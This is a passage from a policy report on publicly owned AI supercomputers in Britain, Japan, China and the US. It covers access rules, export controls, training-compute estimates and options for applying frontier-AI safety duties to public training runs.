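Bristol has a power that the parliamentary committee found missing from British law. It can halt a program to protect the system or other users, and end a user's access if the use poses a security risk to the machine or anyone else. Bristol could therefore stop a dangerous training run, but it couldn't recall a model once the developer had copied the weights elsewhere.

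The government's grant to Bristol contains a broader ethics clause that requires the university and the funding agency to bring ethical issues to the relevant approval body. But the grant's definition of the project excludes users' research on Isambard-AI, so the clause covers how Bristol builds and operates the machine but not the models that other institutions train on it.

### ABCI, GENIAC and their users

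The AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI) belongs to AIST, a national research institute under Japan's economy ministry. The current version, ABCI 3.0, opened fully in January 2025 at Kashiwa, near Tokyo, with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. It is slightly faster than Isambard-AI.

Companies, universities and public institutes can buy time on ABCI. This is simpler than in Britain, where companies get public computing time as a subsidy and have to satisfy the subsidy rules. AIST has also reserved part of the machine for selected language-model projects. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, trained its 13-billion-parameter PLaMo-13B on an earlier version of ABCI in 2023.

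AIST also helps develop models. AIST and the Tokyo Institute of Technology used ABCI to train Meta's Llama 2 models further on Japanese text and released the results as Swallow.

The Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC) is a separate program that Japan's economy ministry started in 2024 with NEDO, a government funding agency. It subsidizes computing for Japanese model developers. The first recipients included Sakana AI, Stockmark, the University of Tokyo and the National Institute of Informatics. GENIAC can pay for commercial cloud computing, so a model with state support may not have been trained on a state supercomputer.

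### Where LLM-jp trained its models

LLM-jp, Japan's largest open language-model project, began in May 2023 with about 30 researchers and had more than 1,500 participants a year later. *LLM-jp* (2024) attributes the project to Japan's dependence on foreign models, which understand Japanese less well, and to the secrecy of the companies that develop them. The project decided to publish its models, its training text and even its failures, including for commercial use.

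Its first two models used mdx, a research cloud that AIST runs jointly with nine national universities and the National Institute of Informatics. When the project started, nobody in the model-building group had solid experience of pretraining a model with more than 10 billion parameters on more than ten nodes. The team set up 128 Nvidia A100 chips, but the network switches failed to spread the traffic between chips properly and lost data. The team couldn't fix this in time, so it trained the first model on 96 chips. The second model used all 128.

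| Model | Machine | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp 13B, version 1 | mdx | 13 billion | 270 billion | 2.1 × 10^22 | 0.2% |
| LLM-jp 13B, version 2 | mdx | 13 billion | 255 billion | 2.0 × 10^22 | 0.2% |
| PLaMo-13B | ABCI (earlier version) | 13 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.2% |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | Google Cloud and Sakura Internet | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% |

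Training of the 172-billion-parameter model, released in December 2024, started on Google Cloud with GENIAC's support and continued on servers from Sakura Internet, a Japanese cloud company, which the education ministry paid for. It took about a third of the compute used for the original Apertus 70B. ABCI 3.0 could have done the whole run in about 12 days at 35% utilization, but it did not open fully until January 2025.

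In December 2025, Japanese newspapers reported a more ambitious government plan to provide about ¥1 trillion over five years to a new company, with SoftBank and Preferred Networks among its backers, that would develop a trillion-parameter model. If that model activated 33 billion parameters per token and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, as in the estimate for Genesis-Science-1, ABCI could train it in about 18 days. If it used all trillion parameters for every token and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, ABCI would need almost two years. SoftBank has its own large AI computers, so the project may not need ABCI in either case.

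### Japan's AI law

Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Its main purpose is to encourage AI research and use. It created an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and requires the government to prepare a national AI plan and guidelines. It doesn't require developers to notify anyone of a training run, test a model or ask permission to release it, and it has no fines.

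The Act covers public bodies as well as companies. Universities and national research institutes such as AIST should try to advance AI research, spread the results, train specialists and cooperate with government measures. Companies that develop, supply or use AI must cooperate, not just try to, though this difference may not matter much in practice because neither duty carries a penalty. The government can also investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights and then offer guidance or advice.

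A Japanese ministry could cite the duty to cooperate when asking a company about a large training run, and the company might find it awkward to refuse. A research institute would be slightly freer to refuse under the Act, but AIST depends on the economy ministry for much of its budget, and the ministry could ask it without citing the Act.

### Public and private developers under the two systems

If a British university trained a model with 10^25 FLOP on Isambard-AI and a British company trained a similar one on rented chips, only the university would have to follow government guidance on AI as a condition of using the machine, hand over information on request and make its results freely available. Bristol could cut off the university's access, while the company's cloud provider would have only the powers in its contract with the company. None of the conditions on the university specifically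 requires a safety test.

In Japan, the Act would apply to both developers wherever they trained their models, with slightly heavier duties for the company. If the government wanted firm conditions on testing or release, it could write them into GENIAC grants or AIST's user agreements without changing the law. Unlike Bristol's access terms, the grant conditions could cover models trained on commercial clouds.

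## What have China's national supercomputing centers built under US export restrictions?

The United States restricts exports to seven of China's national supercomputing centers. One of the seven, in Shenzhen, has nonetheless built LineShine, the world's fastest ranked machine in 64-bit arithmetic. At the best 16-bit training speed published for it so far, LineShine would take about 75 days to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. There is no public record of a Chinese state center completing a training run that large.

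### The Entity List and later rules

Exporters need a license to send US technology to the foreign organizations on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. The requirement also covers re-exports from other countries and transfers within China. The main listings that concern Chinese supercomputing are below.

| Date | Supercomputing centers | Chip designers, builders and institutes | Stated reason |
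|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Changsha, Guangzhou, Tianjin | National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) | Suspected use of the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 machines in nuclear explosive activities |
| June 2019 | None | Sugon, Higon, two Chengdu Haiguang chip firms, Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Military links, and the leading role of Sugon and the Wuxi institute in exascale development |
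| April 2021 | Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi, Zhengzhou | Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics, Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center | Support for China's military, its modernization or its weapons of mass destruction programs |
| March 2025 | None known | Nettrix, Suma Technology, Suma-USI Electronics | Help in developing exascale supercomputers |

The restrictions began in August 2014, when, according to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*, the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed an export license for processors meant for Chinese supercomputer projects. Six months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) stated that NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards to build the two Tianhe machines. BIS still promised to consider each license application on its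 merits.

Later listings were stricter. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), set a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS will normally refuse a license. BIS also reported in the rule that NUDT had continued to buy goods under another name, at four addresses missing from its entry. BIS added the name and addresses, but a buyer can still avoid the listing by using a new name.

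The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center" as one of the Shenzhen center's other names. TOP500 credits an organization of that name with building LineShine. Dongarra dates the start of hardware development to 2023, so the whole project took place after the listing.

The March 2025 listings covered more than 80 organizations, over 50 of them in China. Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units* names the three companies in the table's last row. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds Over 80 Companies to Entity List* (2025), one stated aim was to restrict China's ability to acquire and develop exascale computing for military applications.

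In October 2022, BIS had also added a control based on use. An exporter needs a license to send chips or many other items to China if it knows they are for a supercomputer, even if the owner isn't on the Entity List. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflop/s of 64-bit capacity, or 200 of 32-bit capacity, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. Four of LineShine's roughly 90 cabinets would meet that definition. The rule also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software.

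Chinese developers could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule has little direct effect on centers that run their own domestic machines, but it could increase demand for those machines if companies lose access to foreign ones.

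### Leaving and rejoining the TOP500

Before LineShine, a Chinese machine had last led the TOP500 in 2017. Chinese owners stopped submitting new systems to the list in 2022, perhaps to avoid scrutiny and sanctions.

The new Sunway supercomputer is one of the systems missing from the list. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) reports that it has 102,400 nodes of 13.8 teraflop/s each, for a 64-bit peak of about 1.4 exaflop/s. Its predecessor, Sunway TaihuLight, reached 74% of its peak on Linpack. At the same efficiency, the new machine would score about 1.05 exaflop/s, slightly more than Aurora.

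The same study also used a 256-node pilot version of LineShine, so the design was working by August 2025. The Shenzhen center unveiled the full system in April 2026, according to *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026). The system entered the ranking in June.

The center hasn't explained why it ended its silence. It may have had less to lose, because BIS had already listed it and LineShine uses a Chinese processor. Publicity could still put the chip's suppliers at risk, which would explain why the center published the machine's speed but didn't name the companies behind the processor.

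### How LineShine works

LineShine uses LX2 processors, which have 304 Arm cores each, instead of the GPUs found in most new AI supercomputers. Each core has a vector unit, which works on rows of numbers, and a matrix unit, which multiplies small blocks of numbers. A program can therefore switch between ordinary code and matrix multiplication without sending data to a separate chip.

The LX2 reaches 241 teraflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with about 990 for the Nvidia chip in JUPITER. The LX2's 16-bit speed is only four times its 64-bit speed of 60.3 teraflop/s. LineShine therefore leads on Linpack but not on HPL-MxP.

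Each LX2 also has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside the processor package, which can supply about 4 terabytes per second, and 256 gigabytes of slower DDR5 memory outside it. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on a whole-brain simulation, reports that the full machine has 22,680 nodes with two processors each.

LineShine has plenty of memory for a large model. Training requires 16 bytes per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model needs about 16 terabytes, which would fit in the DDR5 of 32 nodes. Moving the data quickly is harder. Each processor has eight groups of cores, each with its own share of HBM. *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports 450 gigabytes per second when a group read its own HBM and only 45 when it read from the other processor in the node. Programmers have to decide which data to keep in the small, fast HBM and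 when to move it.

The LX2 chip's designer and factory are undisclosed. Peddie's *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs* attributes the chip to Huawei. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* does the same, but the article says the designer could be Huawei, Huawei together with the center, or another Chinese organization. Some programs on LineShine use Huawei's math library, which suggests that the chip is compatible with Huawei's software but doesn't settle who designed it.

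### The 1.54 exaflop/s training run

The "1.54 exaflops" in the Tom's Hardware headline is the speed Zhang and colleagues reached when training one model in 16-bit arithmetic on 20,480 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes, not the speed of LineShine itself. The nodes they used have a theoretical 16-bit peak of 9.8 exaflop/s, so utilization was 15.7%. The full machine's peak is about 11 exaflop/s.

The model has 6.3 billion parameters and reconstructs satellite images. Another program first compresses an image by a factor of 100 to 10,000, which discards most of the detail. The model then fills in plausible detail, using what it learned from years of earlier images of the Earth. Its internal design resembles that of a language model, but it produces images rather than text.

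The 1.54 exaflop/s comes from a short speed test of 20 training steps. The team averaged the time of the last ten, including communication between nodes. A higher figure in the same study, 2.16 exaflop/s, excludes communication and data loading.

At 1.54 exaflop/s, LineShine would need

10^25 ÷ (1.54 × 10^18) ≈ 6.5 million seconds

or about 75 days for a run of 10^25 FLOP, and just over two years for 10^26. That is about two and a half times as long as at the 35% utilization assumed earlier.

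Most of the lost speed comes from inside the nodes, so a better network wouldn't recover it. The program kept 76% of its single-node efficiency when run on 20,480 nodes, so a single node reached only about 21% of its peak.

Better software made training this model about ten times faster, so 15.7% is unlikely to be the machine's limit. With the supplier's standard math library, one training step took 51.3 seconds on a single node. Zhang and colleagues cut that to 5.0 seconds. Placing data more carefully in the HBM halved the time, and new code for the matrix and vector units then made the program more than three times as fast. They also reduced the overhead of PyTorch, a common AI framework, from 24% of the running time to 2%.

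A language model could also perform worse if it processed fewer tokens per step, because each node would have less to calculate between exchanges of data. The full-machine test processed 252 million tokens (here, small pieces of images) per step, about 16 times the largest number Dash and colleagues knew of for an open language model.

Zhang and colleagues also trained an existing model further. On the full machine, the model reached a given error level within 50 steps, while a four-node run had not reached it after more than 5,000. But if each node processed the same amount of data per step in both runs, 50 steps on the full machine covered about 50 times as much data as 5,000 steps on four nodes, so the comparison is weak evidence of how efficiently the model learned. Those 50 steps used about 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/20,000 of 10^25 FLOP, and would take roughly five minutes at the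 measured speed.

### A second exascale machine

A machine called the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS) is probably better suited to AI. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, describe 5,632 nodes with eight GPU-like accelerators each. At 470 teraflop/s per accelerator, the 16-bit peak is

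5,632 × 8 × 470 × 10^12 ≈ 21 × 10^18 FLOP/s

This is almost twice LineShine's peak and about 90% of JUPITER's. The study doesn't name the machine's location, its owner or the maker of its chips, so CNIS may not belong to a national supercomputing center. Its software is compatible with AMD's, and so is the software for accelerators from Hygon, one of the Chengdu firms that BIS listed in 2019. *TokaGLINT* (2026), a fusion simulation, ran on an unnamed Chinese machine whose accelerators match those in CNIS. That machine was probably CNIS or a closely related system.

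*Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026) describes two smaller systems. ORISE has more than 28,000 Hygon accelerators and a peak of 200 petaflop/s. Tecorigin combines Chinese Loongson processors with its own accelerators. The table compares four machines at 35% utilization.

| Machine | Main chips | 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNIS | 45,056 accelerators, maker unnamed | 21 | 16 days | 156 days |
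| LineShine | 45,360 LX2 | 11 | 30 days | 301 days |
| New Sunway | 102,400 SW26010-Pro | 5.7 | 58 days | 584 days |
| Tecorigin | 4,096 T111 | 1.3 | 252 days | 6.9 years |

Zhou and colleagues used CNIS and LineShine to train models that predict the forces between atoms, so that chemists can simulate materials without solving the full quantum equations. This work needs 32-bit arithmetic. Training the largest model, with 11.5 billion parameters, reached 35.5% of peak 32-bit speed on CNIS and 24.4% on LineShine. Nobody has published a comparable 16-bit training result for CNIS.

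These were also speed tests. Because time and computing power were limited, the team fully trained only its smallest model, with 1.09 billion parameters. It matched or came close to the best existing models on many benchmarks in chemistry and materials science. The largest model used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for 30 million examples. One pass through the full dataset of 473 million examples would take about 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or about half a percent of 10^25 FLOP.

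When the team kept the batch size fixed, training was only about four times as fast on all of LineShine as on an eighth of it. CNIS scaled only slightly better. Training a language model with a limited batch size would probably have the same problem.

Yutong Lu, LineShine's chief designer, co-authored both AI studies. Research groups without help from the system's designers may struggle to reach the same speeds.

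### Language models on Sunway, Tianhe and Ascend chips

The new Sunway holds the record for the highest parameter count. In *BaGuaLu*, Ma, He and colleagues (2022) trained a 14.5-trillion-parameter model on it at just over 1 exaflop/s in mixed precision, and showed that the machine could hold a model with 174 trillion parameters. Both were mixture-of-experts models used to test the software, and the study didn't produce a finished language model of either size.

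At 1 exaflop/s, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take almost four months. This is about a third slower than the LineShine result, but the machine has half of LineShine's 16-bit peak performance.

The Tianjin center, which hosts Tianhe machines, announced a Chinese language model called Tianhe Tianyuan in 2023. There isn't enough public information to estimate its training compute.

State laboratories have also used dedicated AI clusters. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen runs one with Huawei's Ascend chips and a 16-bit peak of about 1 exaflop/s. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes a Chinese language model with up to 200 billion parameters, which the laboratory and Huawei trained on 2,048 of these chips. The model was large for its time but was trained on relatively little text, so its training took less than 1% of 10^25 FLOP. At 35% utilization, the cluster would need almost a year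 to perform 10^25 FLOP.

Dongarra lists about ten major uses of LineShine, and none of them is training a language model. A user may have trained one on the machine without publishing the work, since Chinese centers don't have to disclose their users' runs.

### Chinese rules for models trained at state centers

China regulates generative AI mainly when someone offers it to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for people in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service.

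A state center could therefore train a language model with 10^26 FLOP on LineShine and keep it for research without any duty under the Measures. The exemption is broader than the EU's exemption for models developed solely for science, because an organization can also use the model in its own work.

If the center opened a chatbot to the public, it would become a provider like any company, since the Measures apply to any organization or individual offering a service. It would have to:

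- use lawfully obtained training data and respect intellectual property
- prevent illegal content and label generated images and video
- pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, if the service could influence public opinion
- explain its training data and algorithms to regulators when they inspect the service.

It is less clear whether the center is providing a generative AI service if it only publishes the weights. The duties may begin only when someone uses the weights to run a service. That operator would be responsible for the service even if a state center had trained the model. A center that only supplies computing time wouldn't be a provider.

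Unreleased research can still fall under China's trial measures on ethics review in science and technology, which took effect in December 2023. Universities, research institutes and companies need an ethics committee if their AI research touches sensitive ethical areas. Models that can mobilize public opinion need a second review by outside experts. A large language model at a state center could need that second review, while a model that predicts forces between atoms probably wouldn't.

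Neither set of measures has a compute threshold or requires notice of large training runs. Even without such a rule, the government can ask its own centers what they are training, but outsiders have no comparable way to find out.

### Did export controls fail?

Peddie writes that LineShine "proves export controls didn't stop China's HPC [high-performance computing] ambitions". He is right about scientific simulation, because a center under a presumption of denial for export licenses built the machine that leads the Linpack ranking. The machine's 64-bit speed is useful for the kind of weapons research that the first listing was meant to hinder.

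The evidence suggests LineShine is less competitive for AI training. Its peak 16-bit speed is less than 6% of what xAI's Colossus had in March 2025. The Apertus team sustained about 1.3 exaflop/s on 4,096 of the Nvidia chips in Alps, or 38% of that machine. The measured speed using almost all of LineShine was only about a fifth higher.

LineShine also has less than half of JUPITER's peak 16-bit performance, so a center that could buy Nvidia's chips would have little reason to choose this design for AI alone. Tom's Hardware attributes China's CPU-only machines largely to the US bans on GPUs. If so, the controls made AI training slower and more expensive but didn't stop China from building an exascale machine.

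CNIS weakens this defense of the controls. At 35% utilization, it could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in about 16 days, so a lack of computing power wouldn't stop a state center with access to it from training a model at that scale. But a 10^26 FLOP run would take five months, and nobody has published a 16-bit training run that would show whether 35% utilization is realistic.

The factories have not been named, so it is unclear what LineShine shows about the export controls. The machine is strong evidence of domestic manufacturing if a Chinese factory made the LX2, but stronger evidence of weak enforcement if a foreign factory made it or the center relied on parts bought through intermediaries. China had also been developing its own supercomputer chips for years, so some of this progress would probably have happened without the controls.

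China's leading language models come from companies, which have their own clusters and rent others, so the national centers' supercomputers are only part of the country's AI capacity. If the centers can't match frontier training, that doesn't mean export controls have held the companies back to the same extent.

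## Should publicly owned compute face the same rules?

A public developer should probably face the same duties as a company once its training run is large enough, with a separate procedure for classified models. The duties would add little burden today, since no publicly known run on a public machine has reached 10^25 FLOP, let alone the 10^26 threshold in US state laws. The case for an exemption depends on public runs staying small and on existing oversight covering AI risks, and there is good reason to doubt both.

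### The case for equal rules

A model's dangers don't depend on who owns the computer it was trained on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute thresholds on the grounds that governments often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained, or even released. This reasoning applies equally to a model trained at Argonne National Laboratory.

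AI models built for science can be dangerous too. *Future of Compute Review* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022), a submission to the British government, cites scientists who had a drug-discovery AI system look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least. The system proposed several that it predicted to be more toxic than publicly known chemical weapons.

Public machines already support work in neighboring fields. In 2026, a University of Chicago team received 550,000 node-hours on Aurora to design proteins from written prompts, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. At 35% utilization, that time would provide about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 19 times the revoked US order's threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The team may not use much of the time for training, and most protein design is harmless. But no general federal rule would require a report even if the model were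 dangerous.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers the best reply, arguing that safety depends largely on the organization and systems around a model. A system that hundreds of millions of people use creates risks that a model inside one physics department does not. This is a good reason to ask less of a university that keeps its model to itself, but a much weaker one once the university publishes the weights or someone steals them.

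Another argument for applying the same rules is that companies increasingly work on public machines. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the Genesis Mission's partners. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that such collaboration makes the theft of intellectual property more damaging. If a law exempted public machines, companies could use them to avoid its duties. However, most current laws place duties on the developer, so a company that trains a model at Oak Ridge would still have to meet them. The argument is therefore a reason not to exempt public machines, but it doesn't settle what the laboratory's own scientists should have to do.

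Equal rules may also make a government more credible. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) argues that governments should not exempt their own AI from standards they set for others, and should meet higher ones because they exercise public power. It focuses on AI in services such as welfare and healthcare. A laboratory that trains a model for fusion research does not exercise that kind of power, so the argument applies only partly. The argument is more persuasive in diplomacy, because a government that wants other countries to disclose large training runs would struggle to justify hiding its own.

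The most serious worry is that a government could abuse an AI capability that nobody outside it knows about. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, warns that automation could leave no officials to refuse unlawful orders and, in the extreme, could make a coup possible. An ordinary reporting rule would do little to prevent this. Under the revoked US order, an Energy Department laboratory would have reported to the Commerce Department, and both departments answer to the same president. Forethought wants more oversight between branches of government, which here would mean reports to Congress.

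### The case for an exemption

One argument for an exemption is that public centers already answer to ministries, auditors and legislatures, but Canada's experience shows that such oversight can guarantee little. Canadian departments must assess their automated decision tools and publish the results, yet *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) cites a study in which only 4% of 303 tools had a publicly available assessment. These tools have little to do with large training runs, but the finding suggests that a duty to publish achieves little unless someone checks compliance.

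Public training runs are also far smaller than commercial ones. That is true of completed runs, but some teams now have much more machine time than they have been known to use. The project list from INCITE (2026), the main program for awarding time on Frontier and Aurora, gives AuroraGPT 3 million Aurora node-hours. Each node has six GPUs with a 16-bit peak of 458 teraflop/s, so at 35% utilization the award provides

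3 × 10^6 × 6 × 458 × 10^12 × 0.35 × 3,600 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about 120 times the compute used to train AuroraGPT-7B, although the team also needs time for evaluation and later training stages.

In Europe, OpenEuroLLM (2025) received over 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. Ten million hours would provide about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on JUPITER alone, but only 4 × 10^24 on Leonardo. The computing time public developers already have therefore brings them close to the EU threshold, but the threshold in US state laws is ten times higher.

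A better objection is that the rules would burden academic teams. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that a compute threshold automatically spares smaller developers, because the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. That protection can fail on a public machine, where teams may use compute they couldn't afford to buy. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 8 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, worth €16 million at an assumed price of €2 per hour. A small team could get that time free and still be unable to pay a compliance officer. The better solution is for the computing center to employ compliance specialists whom all its users can share.

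Classified work needs its own procedure, because a weapons laboratory can't publish its test results. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum from June that already requires testing and evaluation of AI systems across the national security agencies.

A separate procedure can be just as strict. Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* criticizes the Biden administration for largely exempting security agencies from its rules on government AI. The article calls for the same minimum standards for all agencies, with narrow and public exceptions, and for an independent oversight body like the board that reviews US counterterrorism programs. It is about uses such as facial recognition, but the approach would also suit a model trained at Livermore. Inspectors with security clearances could apply the same tests and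 report to Congress in secret.

### What centers publish about a large run

An outsider can learn how much machine time a project received, but usually not whether its model could help someone build a weapon. The INCITE entry for AuroraGPT lists the project's leaders, machine time, main tasks and planned range of model sizes. Another entry records an award of 700,000 Frontier node-hours to a team that plans to train a 100-billion-parameter model on the health records of US veterans. Doctors could use the model to identify patients at higher risk of suicide. Neither entry mentions a risk assessment or describes how the team will protect the model's weights.

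Oak Ridge's security checks are more thorough than these entries suggest. According to the *2024 OLCF Operational Assessment Report* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025), an export-control officer reviews every project and assigns it to one of three categories. If a project involves sensitive subjects or data, its leader must attend a security briefing before work starts. The center also verifies each user's identity and has special rules for health records.

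These checks cover users, topics and data, but not what a finished model can do. The center has a tool that searches stored AI datasets for malware and unwanted data. Abraham and colleagues list safety scans of users' own language models as future work.

Here is how the published information compares with the duties in frontier laws.

| Duty in one or more frontier laws | Oak Ridge and INCITE | EuroHPC |
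|---|---|---|
| Estimate the total training compute | Publish the award in node-hours | Publishes some awards in GPU-hours |
| Assess the model's risks | Nothing in the two entries above | Not a standard commitment for AI Factory users |
| Protect the weights | General security for the center's systems and sensitive data | Not a standard commitment for AI Factory users |
| Report serious incidents within days | A yearly count of security events on the center's systems | Not a standard commitment for AI Factory users |
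| Publish basic facts about a released model | Scientific papers | A report to EuroHPC after the project |

The EuroHPC column shows what EuroHPC JU generally asks of AI Factory users. Users must acknowledge the machine in publications, contribute to public events and submit a report when they finish. Individual calls can add conditions.

The published information also arrives late. Oak Ridge tracked 21 unusual security events in 2024, none of which led to a break-in, and published the count in April 2025. By comparison, New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Papers take even longer. Oak Ridge first counted 495 publications from 2023 that had used its machines, and a year later its count for that year had risen to 560.

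### Duties on the training run

A legislature could place duties on any institution that trains a model above a threshold, whatever its legal form or revenue. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* groups the usual proposals for companies into four duties:

- notify the government before a frontier training run
- describe the developer's physical security and cybersecurity
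- report large data centers and large computing jobs for foreign customers
- share the results of safety tests.

The EU comes close to applying the same rules to publicly owned compute when developers plan to release their models. In the United States, only Congress could reliably bind the national laboratories, because intergovernmental immunity limits the states' power to regulate federal operations. The law could make the researchers' employer responsible, so that a team with no legal identity would still have to file reports through its employer.

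The relative cost of complying depends heavily on the threshold. At the same €2 per hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about €160 million in computing. If tests and paperwork cost €2 million, they would add just over 1% to the cost of that run, but more than 12% to the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run.

A rule based on training compute would miss some dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Models like it also do better with more computing time per question, which a training threshold doesn't count. And a rule aimed only at models wouldn't cover a developer that let someone steal a valuable training method.

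One proposal would instead regulate developers that spend above a set amount on AI research each year, with $1 billion as an illustration. This works well for large companies, which it would cover wherever they trained their models. But a public training run costing €160 million would fall far below the limit, unless the institution also spent heavily on other AI research. A spending test alone would nearly exempt public compute, so a law meant to cover laboratories also needs a test that applies to individual training runs.

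### Conditions on machine time

Public bodies could act faster by attaching safety conditions to the computing time they award, because this usually requires no new law. Heim and Anderljung propose tiered access, in which larger awards require more review of how a team will prevent harm. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues repeated the idea in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, after that review made no practical recommendations on AI risks.

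Such a review could fit into INCITE's selection process. Panels of scientists judge the proposals over four months, the computing centers check that each project is technically ready, and a committee makes the final choice. For 2026, it chose 75 projects from 143 proposals. The criteria that Oak Ridge describes do not include safety. The program could ask every applicant to estimate a model's total training compute, including work on other machines, and send only the largest projects to a safety panel. This would mainly take up reviewers' time and cause some delay for those few teams.

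Other programs could add conditions before their rules are final. In its *UK Compute Roadmap*, the UK government promises a new way of allocating public compute. California's planners have yet to recommend who should use CalCompute.

A more expensive condition would be for the public program to host powerful models itself. Users would send requests over the internet without downloading the weights, so the program could monitor use and block dangerous requests. Heim and Anderljung recommend this for models trained with public compute. Hosting would require chips and staff for as long as people used the model, and it would conflict with rules such as Bristol's, which require users to make their results freely available.

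Conditions on awards would not apply to anyone who gets computing time another way. INCITE distributes only 60% of the available time on its machines, and its rules don't cover customers who pay for time on Lux or staff who train classified models. After a run, a center can do little more than refuse the team further time.

### Logs kept by the host

Centers could also log every project that might have passed a threshold and report it to a regulator. Egan and Heim proposed something similar for cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Like banks, the companies would verify their largest customers' identities, report high-risk ones and refuse service when the government required it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing that providers log all use under verified identities.

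A legislature could require this of every host, and a ministry or EuroHPC could require it of public hosts by contract. Public centers already track machine time by project, so a first filter would take little work. An Aurora node can perform at most about 10^19 16-bit operations an hour, so a project with fewer than a million node-hours can't reach 10^25 FLOP there, and the center could ignore it.

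The filter would also catch projects unrelated to frontier AI. One INCITE team, for example, has 2 million node-hours on Aurora to simulate quarks, twice the minimum needed for 10^25 FLOP. Someone would have to ask what each flagged project was doing, though a center with a few dozen large projects could manage that.

Logs are less useful when a developer splits training across several centers. OpenEuroLLM could pass a threshold using four machines without passing it on any one, so the centers would need to combine their records. A log would also miss a team that adds a small amount of training to a powerful open model. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme can't catch every malicious user, and warn that a very low threshold would produce too much information to be useful.

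Someone has to act on what the logs show. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that compute providers could supply both the monitoring and the graduated sanctions that a shared resource needs. If a team hid the size of its run, a center might first warn the team, then cut its computing hours, and finally ban it.

### Voluntary safety frameworks

The laboratories could adopt safety frameworks like those of the large AI companies, without waiting for Congress or a regulator. A framework would set out which dangerous abilities a laboratory tests for, how it protects its models' weights and which test results would make it stop. The main cost would be skilled testers, whom several laboratories could share.

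The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes a secure catalog with a summary document for each model, and open tools for testing models' safety and scientific accuracy. But it sets no level of danger at which a laboratory would have to stop training or withhold a model.

The companies' record is a reason not to rely on promises. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, says the top three AI companies have all weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years. A public laboratory has less commercial pressure to do the same, but it may face political pressure to deliver a model on time. Its framework would also normally cover only its own staff, not a university team that brings its own code.

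The Energy Department could make the frameworks binding by adding them to the operators' contracts, as it does with its other orders. The frameworks would then apply to staff projects and classified models, which conditions on outside users don't cover. But the department would be enforcing safety rules on work it had ordered and paid for, so the results would also need to go to Congress or an independent body.
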